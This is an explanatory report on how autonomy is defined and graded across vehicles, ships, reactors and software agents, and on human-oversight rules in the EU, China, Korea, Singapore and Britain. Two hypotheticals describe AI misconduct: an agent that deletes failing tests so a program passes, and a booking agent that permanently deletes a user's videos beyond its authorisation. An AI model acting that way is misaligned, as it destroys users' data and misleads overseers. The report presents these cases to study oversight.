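Antsaklis and colleagues treat autonomy as the aim and intelligence as one way to achieve it. Their example is route planning, which began as an AI problem. As engineers understood it better, they solved more of it with conventional algorithms. A vehicle that plans its own route is just as autonomous when its planner no longer counts as AI.

In *From Unmanned Systems to Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, the Chinese control engineers Chen, Sun and Wang (2022) define autonomous intelligent systems, a term that China's 2017 plan left undefined. They describe unmanned systems that combine autonomy, the ability to plan tasks and movements, with intelligence, the ability to make decisions and reason. These systems carry out general-purpose tasks with little or no direct human involvement. The boundary between the two abilities is debatable, since Antsaklis and colleagues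 count planning among the intelligent methods.

A program that reads X-rays better than any doctor, but only when a doctor submits one, is highly intelligent but has very little autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measurements, reports Feng and colleagues' argument that designers can set autonomy separately from capability, and Morris and colleagues' view that greater autonomy will become achievable as AI grows more capable. Both can be right, because capability limits how much autonomy a developer can safely give a system, but the developer still decides how much to give it.

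Agency means acting on the surroundings to pursue a goal. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to reach its goals. Because the definition requires only that the entity be automated, an agent need not be autonomous, and *Defining AI Agents* notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Read literally, the definition nearly covers a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches on the boiler to reach a target. A modern software agent differs from a thermostat mainly in the range of actions available to it.

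### Six hard cases

For questions of safety, the most useful definition of autonomy is a system's capacity to choose its own actions toward an overall goal set by people, in conditions not fully foreseen, without human direction at each step. In automation, by contrast, a machine carries out a task by a procedure fixed in advance. The table applies this definition of autonomy and four others to six systems. Most of the entries are interpretations, since the published definitions mention few of these systems by name.

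| System | Automated (ISO/IEC) | Autonomous (ISO/IEC) | AI system (EU) | Autonomous control (Antsaklis and colleagues) | Chooses actions toward a given goal in unforeseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No, if its rules are fixed | Low degree | No |
| Anti-lock brakes | Yes | No | No, if their rules are fixed | Low degree | No |
| Conventional aircraft autopilot | Yes | No | No, if its rules are fixed | Low degree; the crew handles serious failures | Very little |
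| Robotaxi | Yes | No | Yes | High degree, if it also copes with its own failures | Yes |
| Trading program | Yes | No, unless it can change its own task | Only if it uses AI techniques | Depends on how it handles faults and unusual markets | Depends on the design |
| Software agent with tools | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partial; it can recover from some errors | Yes |

Anti-lock brakes release and reapply brake pressure many times a second when a wheel is about to lock. They work on patches of ice their engineers never saw, and they act too fast for a driver to approve each release. But the driver decides to brake, and the system acts only for moments. The international standard for driving automation, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, excludes emergency braking and stability control because they intervene only briefly, and the same reasoning would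 exclude anti-lock brakes. Neither ISO/IEC nor the EU includes duration in its definition.

A conventional autopilot can operate independently for a long time but has little ability to cope with failure. Antsaklis and colleagues describe the usual method of flight control, in which engineers design a controller for each of several operating conditions and a scheduler switches between them. The aircraft can fly for hours this way, but if its airspeed sensors disagree, the autopilot may disconnect and return control to the crew. EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, uses the word "autonomy" sparingly. It uses "advanced automation" for its highest category of AI, in which the person in charge may be far away or absent.

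Trading programs show the weakness of classifying systems by method. One program might sell whenever a share falls 5 percent in an hour, and another might use a neural network to decide when to sell. Both trade all day without supervision, and either could worsen a crash. Only the second clearly falls under the EU definition. bidt makes a similar point about weapons, arguing that victims' relatives would probably care little whether engineers wrote the behaviour or a machine learned it. US policy on autonomous weapons also depends on what a weapon can do without its operator, whatever the method.

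ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy is hardest to apply to software agents, the systems for which it matters most. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent may have pursued the goal as written, but badly, or it may have replaced the programmer's goal with a different one. It meets the definition only in the second case, and an observer cannot tell from the deleted files which case occurred.

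### A property of the machine or of the situation

Bradshaw and colleagues think that the search for a better definition of an autonomous machine is a mistake. They note that no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation, while even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A home thermostat works well unattended in a living room but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The device is the same in both places, so its autonomy cannot be a property of the device alone. They conclude that "autonomy" describes how a machine, its work and its situation fit together.

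A 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, criticised the habit of treating autonomy as a "widget", a component that a buyer can order. The board said that the attempt to define autonomy this way had wasted time and money, and that autonomy is better understood as a capability of the larger system that people and machines form together.

Bradshaw and colleagues call it over-trust when a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify in a given setting, and under-reliance when it has less, as with the Mars rovers. Uber's test car in Tempe had no provision for people who crossed the road away from a crosswalk, so its ability to cope could change within a single street while its freedom to drive stayed the same. Describing the car simply as "autonomous" would leave out this danger.

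Bradshaw and colleagues go further and call the term "autonomous system" a misnomer, because nothing is competent at every task in every setting. This part of their argument is weaker. People call a swimmer strong without meaning that the swimmer could cross the Pacific, and the German definition already refers to a given goal. Bradshaw and colleagues also forecast that even the brightest machines would remain limited in generality, which looks dated now that one software agent can repair a program and book a trip. But an agent that does both well may still do a third task badly, so their point about tasks and settings holds.

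Regulators can argue that they need a property they can check, preferably before harm occurs. Chesterman (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* that autonomous systems expose gaps in regulation that assumes people are at the centre. The European think tank interface proposes classifying AI agents by their autonomy, so that courts can judge whether each party took reasonable care given its power to prevent harm. For example, if a user has little control over an agent, its developer and provider would bear more of the liability. Courts could not apply this classification if "autonomous" meant something different in every case.

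This reply shows why the law needs categories, but not that the existing ones work. The EU requires only "some degree" of independence, which is so easy to meet that an inspector has little to check. The European Commission itself says that nobody can determine automatically which systems count as AI.

Controllability is a more concrete concept. ISO/IEC describes control points, such as a switch that lets a person act on a system, and the transfer of control from one controller to another. It also says developers can test whether control is effective. For example, an inspector could press the stop button on a warehouse robot and measure how far it travels before stopping. The result would depend on the robot's load and the floor, as Bradshaw and colleagues would expect, but the inspector can record both.

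The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation includes the setting in its definition of autonomous mobile machinery. As bidt quotes it, such machinery has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work within its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". A driverless tractor could therefore be autonomous in a fenced field but not on the road beside it. bidt objects that the tractor would stop being autonomous as soon as one safety function failed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the working area and the operator's role in the definition and moving the safety functions to a separate requirement.

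## Scales that grade how much is delegated

Lawmakers who write the operator's role into a definition need a way to state how large that role is. Someone supervising a driverless tractor might approve every turn, intervene occasionally, or never intervene. Engineers have used numbered scales for this since the 1970s, and many of today's scales draw partly on one that two American researchers developed for underwater robots.

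### Ten levels for an underwater arm

In the 1970s commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and nobody could yet build a robot that did their work alone. A remotely operated arm was a practical compromise, with an operator at the surface sharing the job with a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, graded the ways of sharing it in ten steps. Suppose the arm has to take a nut off a bolt. In the wording that later became standard, the levels are roughly these:

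1. The computer gives no help, and the operator decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the operator asks.
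9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to report.
10. It decides everything and ignores the operator.

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer waits for approval, so the nut stays on if the operator has dozed off. At level 6 the computer removes it unless the operator objects in time. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work but tells the operator less about it. The scale therefore mixes who decides with how much the operator finds out. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

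The ten levels also treat a job as a single decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It grades each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

An airliner's collision-avoidance system shows why it helps to rate each function separately. The system tracks nearby aircraft and works out whether one is on a collision course, without the crew's help. It then tells the pilot to climb or descend, and in most airliners the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. So the first two functions are almost fully automatic and the last is manual. On the ten-level scale, the system would get a 4 for suggesting one action, as would a program that recommends a film.

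Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate. They warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judged a design mainly by how it affects its users, including their workload and grasp of the situation, and only then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of mistakes. For air traffic control, they favoured automating most information gathering and analysis, but much less of the high-risk decision-making.

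### Six levels for cars

The best-known scale is J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International. It dates from January 2014 and has six levels.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | If the system cannot cope | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
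| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the 2021 edition of J3016, classifies adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, as Level 1. The basic cruise control of 1958 doesn't count as driving automation because it doesn't respond to other traffic. From Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of the system's function.

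The decisive step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes even when it gives no warning, while a Level 3 driver may look away until the system signals the driver to take over. Two cars could therefore make the same movements on the same motorway and be at different levels. At Level 4 the system no longer needs a driver to respond, because it can bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, the safest state it can reach unaided, such as being parked at the roadside. Levels 1 to 4 apply within an operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which the system is meant to work.

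SAE has kept the level numbers stable while revising the explanations around them. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) kept the original names, numbers and distinctions while clarifying how Levels 0 to 2 differ. The 2021 revision, produced jointly with ISO, distinguished Levels 3 and 4 more clearly and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Eley, King and colleagues treat these changes as a record of what the industry was learning, including its struggle to fit hybrid systems into the levels, in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024).

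A J3016 level reflects what the manufacturer intends a feature to do, not how it performed in tests. If a company is developing a car to drive itself at Level 4, the car is classed as Level 4 even during road trials with a test operator behind the wheel to catch its mistakes. A pedestrian therefore cannot tell from the level whether the car drives well or whether someone in it is supposed to be watching.

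### Trains, ships and reactors

The international standard IEC 62290 grades metro automation from 0 to 4. At grade 0 the driver drives on sight. At grade 1 the driver still controls the train, but equipment enforces speed limits and signals. At grade 2 the train runs itself from one station to the next while a driver in the cab watches the track and deals with emergencies, as on London's Victoria line. A grade 3 train has an attendant on board but nobody watching from the cab, and a grade 4 train needs no staff on board.

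The step from grade 2 to grade 3 resembles the step from SAE Level 2 to Level 3, because a person stops watching the way ahead. Railways made this change decades before cars did, and without anything like a robotaxi's perception software. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track, so the train has far less to detect. A grade therefore shows which tasks staff no longer do, but not how hard it was to replace them, which depends mostly on the track.

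Ships raise a different difficulty, since the crew can leave without the machine gaining any decisions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it began reviewing its rules in 2018:

- **Degree 1:** seafarers run the ship with automated processes and decision aids.
- **Degree 2:** people elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board.
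- **Degree 3:** people elsewhere control the ship, with nobody on board.
- **Degree 4:** the ship's own system makes the decisions.

Going from degree 2 to degree 3 removes the crew from the ship but leaves a person in control. A ship can change degree during a voyage, for example by steering itself across open sea and switching to remote control near a port.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of a late draft, the code covers ships that are remotely operated or autonomous, even if they carry a crew. A ship counts as autonomous if its makers designed its equipment or systems to run without human assistance and proved that these can. The code has applied to cargo ships on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026,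 according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 gives a more tentative scale, with five "notional" levels. Plants at Level 0 use no AI. At Level 1, AI helps with work that cannot affect the plant's safety, security or control. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person checks the recommendations and carries them out. At Level 3, the algorithm decides and acts under human oversight, and at Level 4 it runs without relying on people. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

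The step from Level 1 to Level 2 depends partly on what is at stake, which none of the transport scales take into account. The NRC also defines autonomy unusually, reserving "autonomous" for systems in which training on data determines both when to act and what to do. A reactor protection system acts without operator approval when readings cross set limits, but the NRC classes this as automation because engineers fixed the rule in advance. A plant could therefore leave its emergency shutdown entirely to machinery and still be at Level 0. The scale is better for identifying unfamiliar technology than for measuring how much operators have delegated. In September 2026 the NRC held a public workshop on the regulatory and technical questions AI raises for the nuclear sector.

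### Five roles for the user of a software agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades software agents by the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels with an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
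|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, they divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only if it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step |
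| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level, so the levels differ in how its developer has set it up. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. An agent with access to email, files and a bank account has much more agency, but very little autonomy if it has to ask before every step. It could still do far more damage than the first agent if its user approved a bad request.

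Labels from different scales are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is Level 2 and refers to an AI that helps only when someone calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is Level 3 and refers to the user, while the agent takes the initiative. Converting between scales can also be imprecise. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), which proposes five levels for software development, can match each one only to an indicative range of Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

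### One driving system, three ratings

One example is a car that follows its lane on a motorway, keeps its distance and changes lanes to overtake. It signals for a few seconds before changing lanes and shows on a screen what it is doing. The driver has to watch the road throughout and can take over at any moment.

| Scale | Rating | Position on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 (0 to 5) | 2 | Below the middle | The driver has to watch the road |
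| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | 6 for changing lanes, 7 for steering and braking | Above the middle | The car acts without approval, after a chance to veto or with a report |
| NRC (0 to 4) | 3 | One step from the top | The machine decides and a person supervises |

All three ratings are defensible. The NRC wrote its levels for power plants, but its description of Level 3 fits the car almost word for word. The ratings differ because J3016 levels depend on what the driver still has to do, while Sheridan and Verplank's depend on what the computer does if nobody objects. If the manufacturer improved the system enough for drivers to read a book until it alerts them to take over, the J3016 rating would rise to 3. Sheridan and Verplank's ratings would not change, even though the driver would no longer have to watch the road.

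Used alone, Feng and colleagues' scale supports two different ratings of the car. The driver can take over at will, as a collaborator can at Level 2, but the car never asks the driver for advice, which is typical of Levels 4 and 5. A driver who judges the car by how much it does will probably rate it too high and may stop watching.

### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Defense Department abandon levels of autonomy. Its main reason was that a machine does many things at once and people delegate them separately. A drone might follow its route by itself while one person points the camera and another replans the mission by hand. This division of work might change during landing, so no single level describes the whole flight.

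The task force also blamed military planners for misreading Sheridan's work. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but planners treated it as a series of stages for development programmes to work through. According to the task force, this drew attention to the machine and away from the displays and tools its operators needed. The resulting designs failed in unexpected conditions, and the services had to add staff to compensate.

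The Defense Science Board reported that a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft commonly needed 170 people. But it attributed this to demand outgrowing the original design, with 85 continuous patrols instead of the expected 20, so the figure is weak evidence against levels of autonomy. The rest of the case against levels is expert judgement, drawn from a review of many studies that the Defense Department had paid for. The task force did not compare programmes that used levels with those that did not.

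The task force wanted designers to record, instead of a number, whether the person or the computer does each mental task, at every rank from vehicle operator to mission commander and in every phase of a mission. It also wanted them to state the trade-offs in their designs, for example when software that plans perfectly for expected conditions adapts badly to surprises.

Later research on operators supports part of this criticism. Jamieson, Skraaning and Kaber, who study how people work with automation, agree that levels-of-automation models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in practice. If so, a designer cannot predict from a level how an operator will perform.

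A level also doesn't specify the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. A shuttle that circles a fenced campus at 15 km/h and a robotaxi that crosses a city at night in the rain can both be Level 4. J3016 requires the manufacturer to specify these conditions, but advertisements and news reports usually give only the level.

Unlike designers, lawmakers need a line that puts a system on one side or the other. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking called J3016 the de facto global standard after the US Department of Transportation adopted its six levels in federal policy on automated vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, cites J3016 as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

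A law can set a threshold for autonomy without adopting a graded scale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which does not mention SAE levels, treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. This threshold is close to the line between SAE Levels 2 and 3, and a court can apply it without deciding what separates Level 4 from Level 5.

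A label is shorter than a statute and can warn buyers that a car still needs their supervision. SAE's chart for the public uses blue for the levels that need human supervision and green for those that do not. Buyers probably learn more from these two colours than from the six levels. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reported that one aim of the 2021 edition was to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous, which suggests that the numbers alone had not made this clear after seven years.

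Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. If the developer gave the agent access to a database, the certificate would lapse until the agent passed a new review. They do not treat the level as a measure of danger, and conclude that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a user to click "approve" first.

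The test on which the certificates would depend can underrate an agent's autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds more and more human help until it reaches a passing score. The amount of help determines the level, and an agent that passes alone gets a 5. A poor agent that never asks for help would fail alone, pass only with a lot of help, and get a low rating, although in ordinary use it would carry on unsupervised and make mistakes. The test measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much it asks for, even though Feng and colleagues set out to separate capability from autonomy. An evaluator could avoid the error by also recording how often the agent stops to ask when nobody has offered to help.

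## What laws and policies require of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can understand, supervise, correct or stop a system. Law and policy use it to address what the people around an agent have to do, which a rating of the agent's autonomy does not settle. Governments differ in which oversight tasks they require and how firmly. South Korea has a law in force, the European Union has one with oversight rules that do not apply yet, and China and Singapore rely mostly on guidance. Britain's prime minister has called for an international agreement that does not exist yet.

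### Three positions and six duties

People usually describe oversight by how a person is involved in the machine's decisions. If a grower using a drone to spray a vineyard is in the loop, the drone waits for approval before each pass. If the grower is on the loop, the drone sprays without waiting for approval, but the grower watches and can intervene. If the grower is out of the loop, the drone sprays with nobody watching. Governments use the same three terms for weapons, which have separate rules.

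These terms cover only what happens while the system is running. A grower who sleeps through the flight may still have drawn the boundary that the drone has to stay inside. It is more useful to divide oversight into six duties:

- **Set limits beforehand.** The grower marks the edges of the vineyard and forbids spraying in strong wind.
- **Approve an action.** The grower confirms a pass before the drone begins it.
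- **Monitor.** The grower watches the drone's position and looks for signs of trouble.
- **Intervene.** The grower sends the drone around a walker and lets it carry on.
- **Stop.** The grower ends the flight, and the drone lands.
- **Review afterwards.** The grower reads the log, finds that spray drifted over a neighbour's hedge, and tightens the wind limit.

A person who approves the drone's actions is in the loop, and a person who monitors it, intervenes or stops it is on the loop. Nobody has to be present during the flight to set limits beforehand or review the flight afterwards, so these are the only forms of oversight left when everyone is out of the loop. Different people can hold these duties. For example, the drone's maker might set a maximum height, the grower might watch the flight, and a regulator might read the logs after a complaint.

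### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out oversight duties for high-risk AI systems. The Act identifies these systems through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or keeping a water supply safe, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts. Suppose a town installs an AI system that tests its drinking water and shuts valves when it detects contamination.

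Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system's maker to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The purpose, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

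Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The maker can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both. At the waterworks, the maker might build a manual override for the valves and tell the town to keep a trained operator on every shift.

Paragraph 4 lists what the maker has to enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

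| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and deal with anomalies | The operator knows that the developers never tested the system on floodwater |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | After a year of correct results, the operator still checks some samples by hand |
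| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The operator reads "0.9" as a 90 percent chance of contamination and not as a concentration |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator reopens a valve that the system shut by mistake |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | After the operator presses stop, the hospital still has clean water |

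Clause 4(e) is the easiest to test, because an inspector can press the button and see where the valves end up. Clause 4(b), which requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, is the weakest, because an operator can know about the bias and still stop checking samples.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks out a face in a station crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. These are some of the authorities most likely to use such systems, so the check could be waived more often than it is applied.

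Most of Article 14 therefore requires a person on the loop, and only paragraph 5 requires approval before action. Other parts of the Act cover setting limits and keeping the logs needed for a later review. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Without that duty, a town could buy a system with an excellent override and assign its oversight to a night guard who had never used the override.

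### When Article 14 applies

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

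An older system, such as a hiring program that a company is already using when the rules start, will be covered only once someone significantly changes its design. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Meanwhile, people in the EU have some rights under older laws. For example, if a program rejects someone's loan application without human involvement, data protection law generally lets the applicant demand that a person look at the decision.

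The 2026 regulation also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether many systems count as high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The valve system at the waterworks would qualify, but a program meant only to cut the pumps' electricity bill would not. The narrower definition is clearer, but because makers define the intended purpose, they have some influence over whether Article 14 applies to them.

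Article 14 does not apply directly to robotaxis or drones. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the officials who write the detailed rules under those laws must take the AI Act's requirements into account. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which includes most industrial robots, into the same group but set a stricter condition for it. The Commission must add safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery that reflect Article 14 and the articles around it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Most of the machines that China listed as autonomous in 2017 will therefore get their European oversight rules from outside Article 14.

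### China's three kinds of decision

In China's May 2026 policy on agents, as translated by Geopolitechs, the ministries want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over it. Agents may not go beyond what the user has authorised. Feng and colleagues assign one level of autonomy to a whole agent, whereas the Chinese policy classifies individual decisions, so a single errand could involve all three kinds.

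The ministries did not say which decisions belong in which group. The Geopolitechs commentary lists some decisions that companies will have to classify, including making payments, deleting files, emailing customers, approving loans and controlling industrial equipment.

Suppose a user in Beijing asks an agent to book two nights in Shanghai for no more than 3,000 yuan. The agent can access the user's payment app and files. One reasonable way to sort its decisions is by whether the user could undo them.

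| Decision | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare trains and hotels | Agent alone | It commits the user to nothing |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Agent alone | The user can cancel it |
| Send the user's identity number to the hotel | Needs authorisation | The user cannot take the information back |
| Pay 1,100 yuan for a non-refundable train ticket | Needs authorisation | The user cannot get the money back |
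| Move a duplicate itinerary to the recycle bin | Agent alone | The user can restore it |
| Permanently delete the user's photos | Reserved for the user | Nobody can restore them, and the trip does not require it |

The user approves the ticket and a room at 1,600 yuan, for a total of 2,700 yuan. The hotel then adds a fee of 400 yuan, which raises the total to 3,100 yuan, so the agent has to go back to the user before paying.

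Next, the agent finds that the phone has no space to save the ticket, and it permanently deletes some old videos to make room. This helps with the booking, and a person watching only for signs of a hostile or broken agent might see nothing wrong. But the user authorised only a trip, so the agent has exceeded its authority. The phone's maker could have prevented this by not giving the agent permission to delete files permanently.

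The deletion also shows the limits of the user's final say. When an agent acts alone, the user may learn what it did only afterwards. The user can still cancel the hotel room but cannot recover the videos. If companies let agents make irreversible decisions alone, the user's ultimate authority over those decisions will have very little effect. This is a good reason to sort decisions by whether they are reversible, although the policy does not require it.

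Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the policy as guidelines. The policy is not a law and mainly gives tasks to ministries and companies, but some of those tasks could lead to binding rules. The ministries support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and they say regulators will decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors.

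Companies have also begun the self-regulation that the policy encourages. In November 2026, 20 organisations, led by a research institute under the industry ministry and including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a voluntary pact on agents. Going by the summary in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), its eight measures include internal oversight, user protection and faster deployment of agents in industry, but none specifically gives users the power to approve or stop an agent's actions.

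In 2021, a national expert committee in China had already published ethical norms that included a broader right to stop AI. Under these norms, people may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may withdraw from it or halt the system at any time. The norms also make people ultimately responsible. They are not legally binding, and they do not specify which people may use these rights, which matters when halting a system affects others. A user can close a chatbot without affecting anyone else, but a passenger who halted a driverless train could trap everyone on board in a tunnel.

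### Korea, Singapore and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to ensure human oversight of high-impact AI, which means AI in listed areas where it can seriously affect people. These areas include the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add others by decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes separate duties under the law, including transparency for generative and high-impact AI and safety requirements for the most advanced models.

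Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the law requires operators of high-impact AI to have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision and to document what they do to keep the system safe. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the more detailed rules. Operators have to define when and how people can intervene, provide ways to interrupt the system and roll back its actions, schedule inspections, and train staff in the system's limits and in when to call for help. They also have to name a responsible manager and provide contact details. Rollback is particularly valuable because it can still help when an overseer notices a problem too late to prevent it.

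The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that the Korean ministry in charge planned "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before any fines. Companies' legal duties would already apply during that period, but a company that broke them could face little more than advice.

In guidance specifically for AI agents, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends that companies set checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's actions, such as those that are high-stakes or irreversible. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the digital development ministry (MDDI), adds that companies should restrict an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data before deploying it. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, after consulting more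 than 60 organisations, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*.

Computer Weekly reports that guidance from Singapore's IMDA warns that agents make automation bias worse, and therefore tells companies to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. A company could do this by adding a few bad requests to the queue each month and counting how many the approvers reject. Article 14 requires makers to help people stay aware of the bias, and an audit of this kind would show whether that awareness had any effect.

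*Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, contrasts China's top-down approach, in which the government picks 19 priority uses, with Singapore's bottom-up one. The two countries differ less on oversight. Both want people to approve some decisions and let agents make others alone, and both leave companies to work out most of the details.

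On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
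- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good

They are not currently binding, but Burnham hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. If "always retain control" also required a person to supervise every machine, it would conflict with British law, since the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for cars that drive with nobody monitoring them. The principle makes more sense as a requirement that people keep the technology as a whole within limits, which is close to what China meant by "controllable" AI in 2017.

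| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Limits and approval | Monitoring, intervening and stopping | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Binding law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people confirm biometric matches | Overseers can monitor, override and stop the system | Logs, under another article |
| China, 2021 norms | Guidance | People can refuse an AI service | People can withdraw or halt the system at any time | People are ultimately responsible |
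| China, 2026 agent policy | Policy guidance; binding standards may follow | Three groups of decisions | Companies can intercept and block actions; users have the final say | Traceable records in key settings |
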